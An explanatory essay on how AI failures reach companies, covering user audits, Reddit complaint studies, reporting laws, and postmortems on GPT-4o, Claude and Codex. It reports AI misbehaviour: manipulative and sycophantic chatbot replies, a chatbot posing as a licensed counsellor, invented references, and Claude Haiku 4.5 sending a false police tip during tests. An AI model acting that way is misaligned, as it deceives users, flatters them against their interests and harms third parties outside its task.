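The same person may blame different parties for different failures. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed eleven pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29. One reply in each pair was manipulative. For example, one praised a user who had stopped taking medication, and another listed Amazon products for someone who had only asked about lighting. Participants said whether either reply felt manipulative, which one they preferred, and who was responsible.

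When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user, while two blamed nobody. When a chatbot supplied academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and two the user. When a chatbot flattered a user excessively, six blamed the user for being taken in. A false licence number looks like something a company chose or allowed, but an invented reference looks like a quirk of the technology, so people who notice one may not think the company has anything to fix.

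Blaming the company did not always make people want to complain. Some planned to check the chatbot's claims elsewhere or tell it to stop advertising. Others felt powerless. One said the only thing they could do about a politically slanted chatbot was not to use it. The company would see that this person had left but would not know why.

In 57 of the 310 cases in which participants recognised manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. One wanted a flattering estimate of their IQ even though they didn't entirely believe it. Companies that rely on complaints will seldom hear about such failures, because users enjoy them.

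The paper's recognition figures conflict. The 310 cases are 82.9 per cent of the total, but the reported average of about 7.5 patterns recognised out of 11 is 68 per cent. The blame figures are more useful for comparing scenarios than for estimating public opinion. The interviewers also asked participants to name someone responsible, which people may not do when they are busy with a task.

Some users publicise failures instead of reporting them to the company. A practitioner interviewed by Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023) for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* said that users had looked for the worst behaviour they could find in the company's models and "made it into a story for social media instead of reporting back to us". The practitioner did not say what those users believed about the company. The users may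 have distrusted it, or just wanted an audience.

### Fifteen everyday audits

A public post can recruit other people to test the same behaviour. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which users investigated harmful behaviour in systems they used, including image search, translation and credit scoring. It describes four stages: someone notices a problem, tells others, forms and tests theories about it, and ideally gets it fixed, though many audits stop before the last stage.

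They examined four cases closely.

| Case | What users believed | How they worked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, race (2020) | Automatic cropping favours white faces | Thousands of people discussed it, and many posted tests | Wide news coverage, and a promise of changes |
| Twitter, gender (2019) | Automatic cropping focuses on women's bodies | A handful of people replied to one post | Very little |
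| Yelp (from 2011) | Yelp hides good reviews of businesses that refuse to advertise | Business owners compared cases on Yelp's own forums | Publicity, and lawsuits that failed |
| Booking.com | The site inflates low hotel ratings | Guests tested it separately and described the problem in their reviews | Little publicity, but a later change to the ratings |

The attention an audit received did not depend on how good its evidence was. Booking.com's guests had found that a hotel with the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10, which anyone could check. A researcher who had come across the problem as a guest later confirmed it in a formal audit. Yelp's business owners never proved their theory, but they had a forum where they could find one another, and their income was at stake.

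A folk theory can develop from accurate observations, as the Yelp owners' did. Some had turned down a call from Yelp's sales staff and then seen good reviews disappear. Others on the forum suggested that the filter was removing reviews that looked fake, for example because the reviewer had no profile picture and few friends. Both theories predict that some owners will lose good reviews after a sales call. To tell the theories apart, someone would have to compare these owners with similar businesses that had bought advertising or never received a call.

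Shen and colleagues argue that users can find harmful behaviour that experts miss, even without knowing how an algorithm works. Their cases support this, since users bring experiences and cultural knowledge that a testing team may lack. But the cases don't establish how often everyday audits by users succeed, because the researchers started with cases they knew and searched the news and social media for more. They were therefore unlikely to find an audit that attracted no attention.

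### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter began using an algorithm in 2018 to crop photographs for previews. The algorithm gave each part of a picture a saliency score, an estimate of how likely people were to look there first, based on records of eye movements. It then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point.

In Shen and colleagues' account, the first complaint about Twitter's image previews came in January 2019. The news site VentureBeat had posted a picture of two women and two men, and the preview cut off both women's heads and showed their chests. Little discussion followed, much of it about whether Twitter or VentureBeat was to blame. Users who thought VentureBeat had chosen the crop had no reason to complain to Twitter.

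The second began by accident in September 2020, when a white user posted screenshots from a Zoom call to show that Zoom's software did not recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only the user, even after he swapped the two sides of the picture.

Other users then joined in. One put the US politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell wherever he was placed. When someone suggested that the algorithm was responding to McConnell's red tie, users swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

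These tests were good at ruling out explanations for a particular picture, but less good at showing a general bias. Swapping the two sides tests the same faces twice, and people had more reason to share a striking result than a dull one. One user pointed out that single examples could not establish a systematic difference (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021, *Image Cropping on Twitter*). Another ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photographs. Even 92 trials were too few to detect a small bias, because chance alone can move the result of so few trials by about 10 percentage points in either direction.

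Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), saying that it had tested the algorithm before launch and found no racial or gender bias. In each trial, it had put two faces into one picture and recorded which face contained the highest-scoring point. It ran 200 trials for each of four comparisons, such as white and Black faces. Twitter acknowledged that it should have published this test, and promised more analysis and more control for users.

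Twitter published the new measurements in May 2021 in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*. An unbiased algorithm would select each group's picture half the time.

| Comparison | Group favoured | Difference from equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 8% |
| White and Black people | White people | 4% |
| White and Black women | White women | 7% |
| White and Black men | White men | 2% |

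The users were therefore right about the direction of the racial bias, but their examples made it look much larger than it was. If the 4 per cent is measured from an even split, the algorithm chose the white person about 54 times in 100. A test of 200 trials would usually miss a difference that small, since chance can move the result by about seven points. Twitter would have needed roughly 1,200 trials for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The company may honestly have found no bias at first because its test was too small.

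The cropping method could also amplify small differences. If one face scores 0.80 and another 0.79, an algorithm that uses the whole picture might include both, but one that uses only the highest-scoring point will centre on the first face every time. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, call this "argmax bias".

Twitter did not confirm the theory about women's bodies. It examined 100 pictures of men and 100 of women, and about three in each group were cropped around something other than the head, such as the number on a sports jersey. This is evidence against a common fault, but the sample was too small to rule out a rare one. Even if no crop in 100 centres on a woman's body, the true rate could be as high as about 3 per cent, which would affect many pictures on a site of Twitter's size. The VentureBeat crop also did happen, whatever the average rate.

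After users complained, Twitter stopped automatically cropping photographs of standard shape in its phone apps. Yee and colleagues argued that even an algorithm that treated every group equally could misrepresent someone, and that people should choose how their own pictures appear. This reason for the change did not depend on how large the measured bias was.

### The Apple Card complaints

Complaints about the Apple Card are another of the 15 cases. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur named Hansson reported that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although she had a higher credit score and they filed joint tax returns. Other customers described similar differences, and many concluded that the card discriminated against women. The complaints led to an official inquiry, which did not support their theory.

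New York's financial regulator began investigating that month after seeing the complaints on Twitter, according to Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021). It interviewed people who had complained and examined records from Apple and Goldman Sachs, the bank behind the card, including data on about 400,000 applicants. The regulator, the New York State Department of Financial Services (2021), found no evidence that the bank had discriminated deliberately or that its rules had an unlawfully unequal effect on women. Women and men with similar credit records had received similar results.

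According to AppleInsider's *Goldman Sachs cleared of Apple Card discrimination claims*, customers complained because they assumed that couples who shared their assets should receive equal credit offers. They were mistaken, because a lender may assess each applicant separately, and two people with a joint bank account can have very different credit histories.

Like the Twitter users, these customers had observed a real difference. Twitter users could test this by changing one feature of a picture and posting it again, but the customers could not reapply as men with the same credit history. They could only compare themselves with their spouses, who differed from them in other ways too. Only the bank and the regulator had the data to compare similar applicants.

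The inquiry compared people with similar credit records, so it cannot show whether those records reflect earlier disadvantages, such as loans taken out only in a husband's name. The regulator also called for stronger and more modern lending rules.

Although the theory failed, the complaints exposed other problems. The regulator criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency. Banking Dive reports that the companies changed a rule that made approved customers wait six months before appealing against their credit terms. A better explanation at the start might have prevented many of the accusations.

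### How industry teams use users' findings

Users whose reports reach a company still have to persuade someone there. Deng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had all involved users in testing AI products for bias and other harmful behaviour. The practitioners valued users' reports partly because their own teams had blind spots. One worked on a language product whose developers did not speak the language, so they could not judge its output without help.

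Five of the 12 also used reports as evidence in arguments with colleagues. One said that business managers took users' accounts of bad experiences more seriously than graphs of a model's unfairness. But all 12 said they needed clear numbers to persuade managers and other teams. When one could offer only "a complex story" and not the percentage of users affected, a product manager called the work "distracting and counterproductive".

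Counting reports can hide the most important one. If 50 people check a list of sentences for offensive language and only one objects to a particular sentence, a majority vote will discard the objection. But that person may be the only one who knows that a word in it is an insult. A single well-explained report can be enough to identify this kind of problem. It isn't enough to show that a coding agent fails more often than last month, because some users will see more failures than usual even if the agent hasn't changed.

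Eight of the practitioners said companies gave priority to certain groups. One said a complaint from researchers at a major institute would come before the same complaint from a single user at a community college, and attributed this to users' "yelling power". Another said business teams sometimes ignored reports from people outside a product's target audience. Users who believe that only public pressure works may therefore be right about some companies.

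Six practitioners worried that user-led testing could damage their company's reputation. One said that an audit report would be extremely useful "if it only goes to us". A company that responds only to publicity therefore encourages users to report failures publicly, which is what these practitioners feared.

The interviews took place at companies that already involved users, with practitioners who had volunteered to discuss this involvement, so other companies may be less receptive. The interviews were also about harmful behaviour, and companies may handle complaints about declining quality differently, for example through the feedback commands in coding tools.

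### What Reddit complaints can and cannot show

Complaints in public forums are easy to collect but hard to turn into rates of failure. *Towards Trustworthy AI* draws on discussions of seven chatbots in 51 Reddit communities, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. The researchers started with top-ranking posts and their comments, and kept 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used GPT-4.1-mini to extract the reported problems and sort them into seven categories from a risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its categories matched the researchers' for 87 per cent of a sample of 200.

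| Category | Share of reported problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | 58.39% | Invented facts, misunderstood requests |
| Accountable and transparent | 16.35% | Confusing features, unanswered feedback |
| Secure and resilient | 9.27% | Outages, ways around safety rules |
| Safe | 6.39% | Dangerous advice, emotional dependence |
| Fair | 4.52% | Stereotypes about a group |
| Privacy-enhanced | 3.85% | Training on users' conversations |
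| Explainable and interpretable | 1.23% | Answers with no clear reasoning |

The paper also gives a reliability share of 61.3 per cent. That figure averages the seven chatbots' separate shares, so a chatbot with few reports counts as much as ChatGPT. The 58.39 per cent figure weights every reported problem equally.

Neither figure shows how often chatbots fail. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many times people had used each chatbot. A popular chatbot can collect more complaints than a rival while failing less often. A single failure can also appear in many comments, and a search that starts with top-ranking posts favours problems that other users found interesting.

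A category's share of complaints can rise even when the number of complaints in it stays the same. If the chatbots became twice as reliable and complaints about reliability fell by half, the share of complaints about safety would rise from 6.39 to about 9 per cent, even with the same number of safety complaints. For the same reason, the finding that safety made up an unusually large share of ChatGPT's complaints does not show that ChatGPT was less safe than its rivals.

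Users are also more likely to report failures they can see. Anyone who looks up an invented citation can tell that it is fake, but discrimination may become visible only when many people compare their results. A low share of reports about fairness or privacy may therefore mean that these problems are rare, or that users seldom recognise them. The data are better evidence of what kinds of problem exist and how users experience them than of how common each kind is.

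Some users of Gemini, Mistral and Claude said companies had not answered their feedback or support emails. These users could reasonably have concluded that writing again was pointless, but the researchers did not follow up to find out whether they did.

### Formal routes and what they leave out

Outside the companies, people can report some failures to public databases and authorities. Each route has its own definition of what counts.

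| Route | Who reports | What counts | Example of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | An event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did | A dangerous weakness that has not yet led to an event |
| EU AI Act | The system's provider | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | A coding agent that fixes fewer bugs than before |
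| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, and the public | Death or injury from stolen or altered models or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain dangerous deception of the developer by a model | A death after bad medical advice from a chatbot, in most cases |
| Proposed flaw disclosure | Researchers and other users | A flaw that violates a safety or other policy, even if nobody has suffered harm | A general feeling that a model has got worse |

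The AI Incident Database is a public collection run by a non-profit organisation. Its editors work mainly from news articles and other published accounts, so it tends to miss failures that nobody has made public. It is useful for finding kinds of harm, and Shi and colleagues drew on 482 incidents from it and a similar database to develop their list of manipulative behaviours. But like the Reddit data, it cannot show how often such harms occur.

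The AI Act's main reporting duty applies to systems the law classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or policing. Providers must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner after a death. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. A separate duty covers providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Users have no duty to report, but they can complain to a national authority if they believe someone has broken the Act.

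SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident. Members of the public can see that someone has been hurt but will seldom know that a stolen model or a loss of control was the cause, and evidence of a model deceiving its developer would usually be inside the company. The public route may therefore be most useful to employees and outside researchers.

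Neither law would cover most of the reliability complaints on Reddit. That is partly deliberate, since an authority that received a report of every wrong answer could not investigate the serious ones. But it leaves the companies to decide how to handle common failures, including those that might later contribute to something worse.

Proposals for flaw disclosure would fill part of this gap by borrowing from computer security, where researchers routinely report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way to send a report to every company whose product may have the same flaw. Companies have tried related ideas on a small scale. Twitter offered rewards in 2021 to people who found biases in its cropping algorithm, and OpenAI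 held a contest for feedback on harmful outputs from ChatGPT.

### A false tip to the police

The people who receive an AI system's mistake sometimes do not know that an AI made it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In one case in July, as Fortune reported that month, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

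The tip was marked as spam. This was a reasonable explanation for a worthless message on a public website, but it gave nobody a reason to contact an AI company. Anthropic was in a better position to trace the tip because it was running the model. Even so, detecting and reporting the tip took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The tip probably did not meet either law's definition of a reportable incident, because it caused no known injury or serious damage. It could count as a near harm in the AI Incident Database, but only after someone who knew Claude had sent it said so publicly.

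## How companies investigated four sets of complaints

When many users complain that an AI product has got worse, the company has to find out whether anything is wrong and, if so, what. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts, called postmortems, of several such investigations. In the four cases below, the companies found real faults, but rarely the ones people had suspected.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

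On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice.

OpenAI has experienced staff try out each new model before release, in sessions it informally calls "vibe checks". A few testers reported that this model "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody identified the problem as sycophancy, so their warnings gave engineers little to test.

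The other evidence favoured the update. It did well on OpenAI's evaluations, although none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their behaviour with that of other users. The first group seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

Users' ratings had also helped create the problem. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as the answer's correctness and safety. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

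Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 5 and 8. If ratings make up 20 per cent of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.4. If they make up 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.2, and training will push the model towards flattery. The numbers are invented, but OpenAI believes its update had a similar effect by weakening the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Other changes, including one to how the model used its memory of users, may have contributed. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

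The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and how much they used the product. A model that has learned to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures approval. The testers' impressions were more independent evidence, so there was good reason to take them seriously. But OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so this case cannot show how reliable such impressions are.

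After the release, OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to hold back a model if testers' impressions are poor, even when the A/B test results look good.

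### Three bugs behind one wave of complaints about Claude

In early August 2025, some users began to report that Claude's answers had got worse. Users commonly suspected that Anthropic was throttling Claude (deliberately lowering the quality of its answers to save computing power). Anthropic denied this in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) and blamed three bugs in the systems that run its models.

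| Bug | Introduced | Effect | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | 25 August | Sometimes excluded the most likely next word | 4 to 12 September |

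The third bug was the hardest to pin down. As Claude writes, software picks each word from those the model gives the highest probabilities. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find these words, and it occasionally returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, engineers had unknowingly hidden the problem with a workaround for a related bug. They removed the workaround in late August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The error then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a user could reasonably have blamed bad luck.

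Anthropic's evaluations missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the program fail, fix the error, and still pass the evaluation, though a user would have to wait longer. Average scores also hid the routing error, which at first affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all those requests had failed, Sonnet 4's overall success rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

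Some users were harmed more than average because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. One user could therefore have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing, and both could describe their experience accurately. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers made the routing error much more common. In the worst hour, two days later, the error affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints jumped on the day of the change, but engineers did not immediately connect the two. Users who thought that the quality of Claude's answers depended on how Anthropic managed its traffic were therefore partly right, although Anthropic's account does not support the idea that it lowered quality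 on purpose.

Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic said its engineers have limited access to users' conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules protect people who give Claude private code or ask it about their health. But an engineer who read a public post saying Claude had been terrible all week often could not open the conversations that would have shown why.

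The early reports were also hard to distinguish from the usual level of complaint, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic announced the first two fixes on its status page, in *Model output quality* (2025), and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. Some outside engineers thought it had drawn the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. A unit test could have compared the fast method of finding likely words with an exact one. That is more direct than checking whether Claude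 solves fewer problems, but it might still have missed an intermittent bug. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast method with the exact one.

### Codex and the search for one large fault

Complaints about Codex increased around the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. Users thought Codex was getting worse, but OpenAI's usage figures and its staff's experience showed no obvious decline. OpenAI still assigned several engineers to investigate full-time. Thibault "Tibo" Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, describes the investigation in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025).

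The engineers first removed differences that could confuse the search. All OpenAI employees switched to the version of Codex that customers used. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags, settings that can turn a feature on for some users and off for others. A small group then spent a week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

They found no single large fault, but they did find several small ones.

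| Problem | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Some older hardware performed slightly worse | Evaluations on each type of hardware, and records of which users stopped using Codex | Removed the hardware |
| Repeated summarising made long sessions less accurate | User feedback, then evaluations | Improved the summaries and added a warning |
| A sampling bug made answers switch language mid-sentence | User reports | Prepared a fix |
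| Codex sometimes deleted and re-created a file after a failed edit | User reports | Planned safeguards and changes to future models |
| Codex retried slow tasks with longer and longer time limits | Sessions that users had submitted | Planned to improve how models handle long tasks |

The hardware finding came partly from users who had not complained. The team built statistical models of which users kept using Codex from hour to hour, and compared this with the hardware, software version and time of day. The company can learn little from one unexplained departure, but from thousands it can learn that one group of machines is causing trouble.

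The summarising problem shows how a product can seem to get worse without an update. When a session approaches the limit of the model's context, Codex has the model summarise the conversation, clears the history and continues from the summary. If the session runs long enough, the model may summarise an earlier summary. An instruction such as "do not change the payment code" might be included in the first summary but left out of the second. The share of sessions that used this feature was growing, so more users would have run into the problem even if the software had stayed the same.

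The sampling bug was much rarer, affecting fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. It arose in software that restricts which words the model can choose, and it caused one user's English answer to end in Korean. A symptom that strange is easy to recognise and report, so the bug may have attracted more attention than its frequency would suggest.

The team also ruled out several explanations. Evaluations showed no regression from web search or from two months of changes to the instructions that Codex gives the model. The text sent to the model had accidentally included two extra line breaks, but they did not affect the model's performance.

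OpenAI concluded that small faults and changes in how people used Codex had together produced the complaints. This is plausible, but the team did not estimate how much each fault had contributed. Rising standards might also explain some of the complaints, and developers were connecting Codex to more outside tools, which OpenAI's evaluations suggested could make it perform worse.

### A fault that the Codex investigation missed

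In January 2026 a user named johnzfitch found another problem. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch explains that Codex had been removing certain environment variables, which are settings that one program passes to another. Some of these variables tell a program where to find shared code libraries. Without them, a program that Codex started might use a slower library, or run on the main processor instead of the graphics card, without warning.

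In one of johnzfitch's tests, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.24 seconds without it. The developer would see only that Codex was slow. If they checked the variables in their own terminal, everything would look normal, because the variables disappeared only inside Codex.

OpenAI accepted the diagnosis and removed the code responsible, which engineers had added as a general security precaution rather than in response to a known threat. In its release notes, OpenAI confirmed that the fault could make programs more than ten times slower and thanked johnzfitch for the investigation. The claim that some graphics-card tasks ran 100 to 300 times slower has less support, since johnzfitch lists no timings for them.

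The dates also support the claim that the October investigation missed the fault. The first affected version came out on 1 October, and OpenAI published its findings on 31 October. Its engineers had run evaluations on every version since 0.40, including the faulty ones from 0.43 onwards, but these would have revealed the problem only if they used a program that depended on the missing variables. OpenAI also monitored delays on its own servers, whereas the affected programs were running slowly on users' computers.

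However, the fault cannot explain the complaints that began around 15 September, because it did not exist yet. It also affected only people with particular setups, such as some scientific computing environments. It may account for some of the slow tasks that OpenAI attributed to the model's persistence, but nobody seems to have checked.

The fault lasted 100 days, but OpenAI merged a fix the day after johnzfitch reported it with a diagnosis and a way to reproduce it. An outsider could diagnose the fault because the code that runs on the user's computer is public. No Claude user could have traced the August 2025 routing error this way, because it was on Anthropic's servers.

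### Laurenzo's analysis of 6,852 sessions

In the spring of 2026, users again complained about Claude Code. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that many believed Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude, or deliberately weakened it, to cut costs or free up computing power for newer models. The most detailed complaint appeared on GitHub in April. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reported that the account that posted it belonged to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD.

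The complaint included an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions from 30 January to 1 April. A copy published by benvanik (2026) as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* adds that Claude wrote the analysis from benvanik's own logs. With so many sessions, the changes are unlikely to be due to chance, but because the sessions were mostly one developer's work, the changes could reflect a shift in that developer's projects or habits.

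The analysis concerned Claude's thinking, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. In early March, Claude Code began to hide this text from users. The share of hidden thinking in the logs rose from 1.5 per cent on 5 March to 58 per cent on 8 March and 100 per cent by 12 March. According to the analysis, this rise matched a decline in quality "precisely", and Claude had become worse at complex work because it was thinking less.

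The logs contained plenty of evidence that Claude's behaviour had changed.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read for each edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measures do not depend on anyone's memory of how good Claude used to be. They also suggest one way quality could suffer, since an agent that edits a file without reading it may repeat existing code or break a rule that the rest of the file follows.

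Other evidence in the analysis was weaker. A script for catching phrases such as "good stopping point" had fired 173 times since 8 March and never before, but benvanik had written it in response to such incidents, so it could hardly have recorded any earlier ones. The analysis also counted 1,498 requests to Claude in February and 119,341 in March, and attributed much of the increase to wasted work. The February figure is probably incomplete, because the developer had typed 5,608 prompts that month and each would normally need at least one request. The analysis also acknowledged that the developer had gone from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more.

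### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on GitHub and on the forum Hacker News (as bcherny). He wrote that the change hid Claude's thinking from users without affecting the thinking itself, and that users could turn summaries of it back on. He added that the missing text had probably distorted the analysis, because a program reading the logs might treat hidden thinking as no thinking at all.

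That objection missed part of the argument, because the analysis had also estimated the length of the hidden thinking from the length of a coded signature attached to each piece. In the 7,146 cases where both the signature and the text were available, their lengths had a correlation of 0.97. By this estimate, the typical piece of thinking shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 later that month, while users could still see all of it.

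Cherny offered two possible reasons for the February decline. Claude Code began using adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, when Claude Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. Anthropic then lowered the default effort setting for that model from high to medium on 3 March. He advised people who wanted more thinking to raise the setting.

Some users answered that they had already done so and still had problems. Cherny asked them to submit their sessions with the /bug command and post the resulting reference numbers. One user posted five. After reading those transcripts, Cherny confirmed that the effort setting had been high throughout. Claude had done no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, such as a software version number. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little thinking to some turns, and suggested turning it off.

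One person who tried the suggestion reported a huge improvement, but the user who had supplied the five sessions turned adaptive thinking off and soon posted more failures. Both judged by only a few tasks, so neither result proves much. Still, the exchange replaced a general complaint with a possible cause that Anthropic could test.

### The causes Anthropic found

Anthropic published its findings on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. It attributed the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and reported no fault in the models or in the service that lets other software use them.

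The first change, which Anthropic dated to 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium. At high effort, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Claude Code displayed a notice about the change, but most users kept the new default, and some complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

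The second was a caching bug, introduced on 26 March. To save money, Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older thinking once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted older thinking on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude still had a record of its actions but gradually lost the reasoning behind them, which made it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also made the system reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which had seemed to be a separate problem.

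The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle, and an unrelated display experiment hid it in most of the sessions engineers tried. Finding the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction to keep the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Anthropic added this on 16 April because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

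These causes overlapped, affected different users, and produced different symptoms, much as the bugs of August 2025 had. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the instructions, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### What Laurenzo's analysis got right

Comparing the dates shows which parts of the analysis hold up.

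| Date in 2026 | Change to Claude Code | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | Files read per edit fall from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls to medium | Files read per edit fall from 3.2 to 2.5 between the weeks of 23 February and 2 March |
| 5 to 12 March | Thinking disappears from view | Estimated thinking stays at about 600 characters |
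| 26 March | Caching bug | Files read per edit fall from 2.0 to 1.6 between the weeks of 23 and 30 March |
| 16 April | Limit on the length of text | Nothing, because the logs end on 1 April |

The analysis was right that Claude's behaviour had changed and probably right that Claude was thinking less, but wrong to treat Anthropic's decision to hide the thinking as the turning point. The number of files read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0, and more than four-fifths of that fall happened before 8 March. Estimated thinking was no shorter after Anthropic hid it than in the first days of March.

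The complaint was correct on one point, that hiding the thinking made the decline harder for users to detect. Several people on Hacker News wrote that they used to read the thinking to see where Claude was going wrong and stop it in time.

Anthropic's postmortem does not explain the February decline either, since the earliest change it lists dates from March. The most obvious possible cause is adaptive thinking, which was introduced at about the time of the decline, and Cherny had found turns without any thinking. The postmortem does not mention it. But Opus 4.6 was released at the same time, and a new model may read fewer files. The number of files read per edit had also fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 a week earlier, before either change. The 21.8 figure covers only three days, so the measure may vary a good deal without any change to Claude Code.

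There is little evidence for the further theory that Anthropic rationed thinking according to demand. The analysis found that, after 8 March, Claude thought about 18 per cent less in the evening and at night than during US working hours, the opposite of what many users expected. It still concluded that the hourly variation pointed to rationing. The most striking peak, at one in the morning, was based on only 13 pieces of thinking.

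Although its explanation was partly wrong, the analysis was still useful to Anthropic because it gave dates and measurements that could point to the right period when checked against a list of changes.

### Turning a complaint into evidence

The main weakness of a public complaint is that engineers cannot see what happened. The commands /bug and /feedback let users submit a session, so the company can examine the conversation and settings without searching through everyone's private work. In Cherny's exchange with users, submitted sessions quickly ruled out the most obvious explanation, that the users had left the effort setting on medium.

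OpenAI improved its /feedback command at the start of the Codex investigation. Users could mark a result as good, bad or a bug, and add a description. Engineers could then trace the session to the exact hardware that ran it. OpenAI also publicised the command because it needed enough reports to notice if one group of machines was producing unusually many bad results. Tibo reports that the team was soon sorting more than 100 issues a day.

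Like complaints on Reddit, these reports help engineers identify a fault but do not show how common it is. Some people will also give up while trying to send one. The user who sent Cherny five sessions complained that retrieving the reference numbers had been "an absolute chore".

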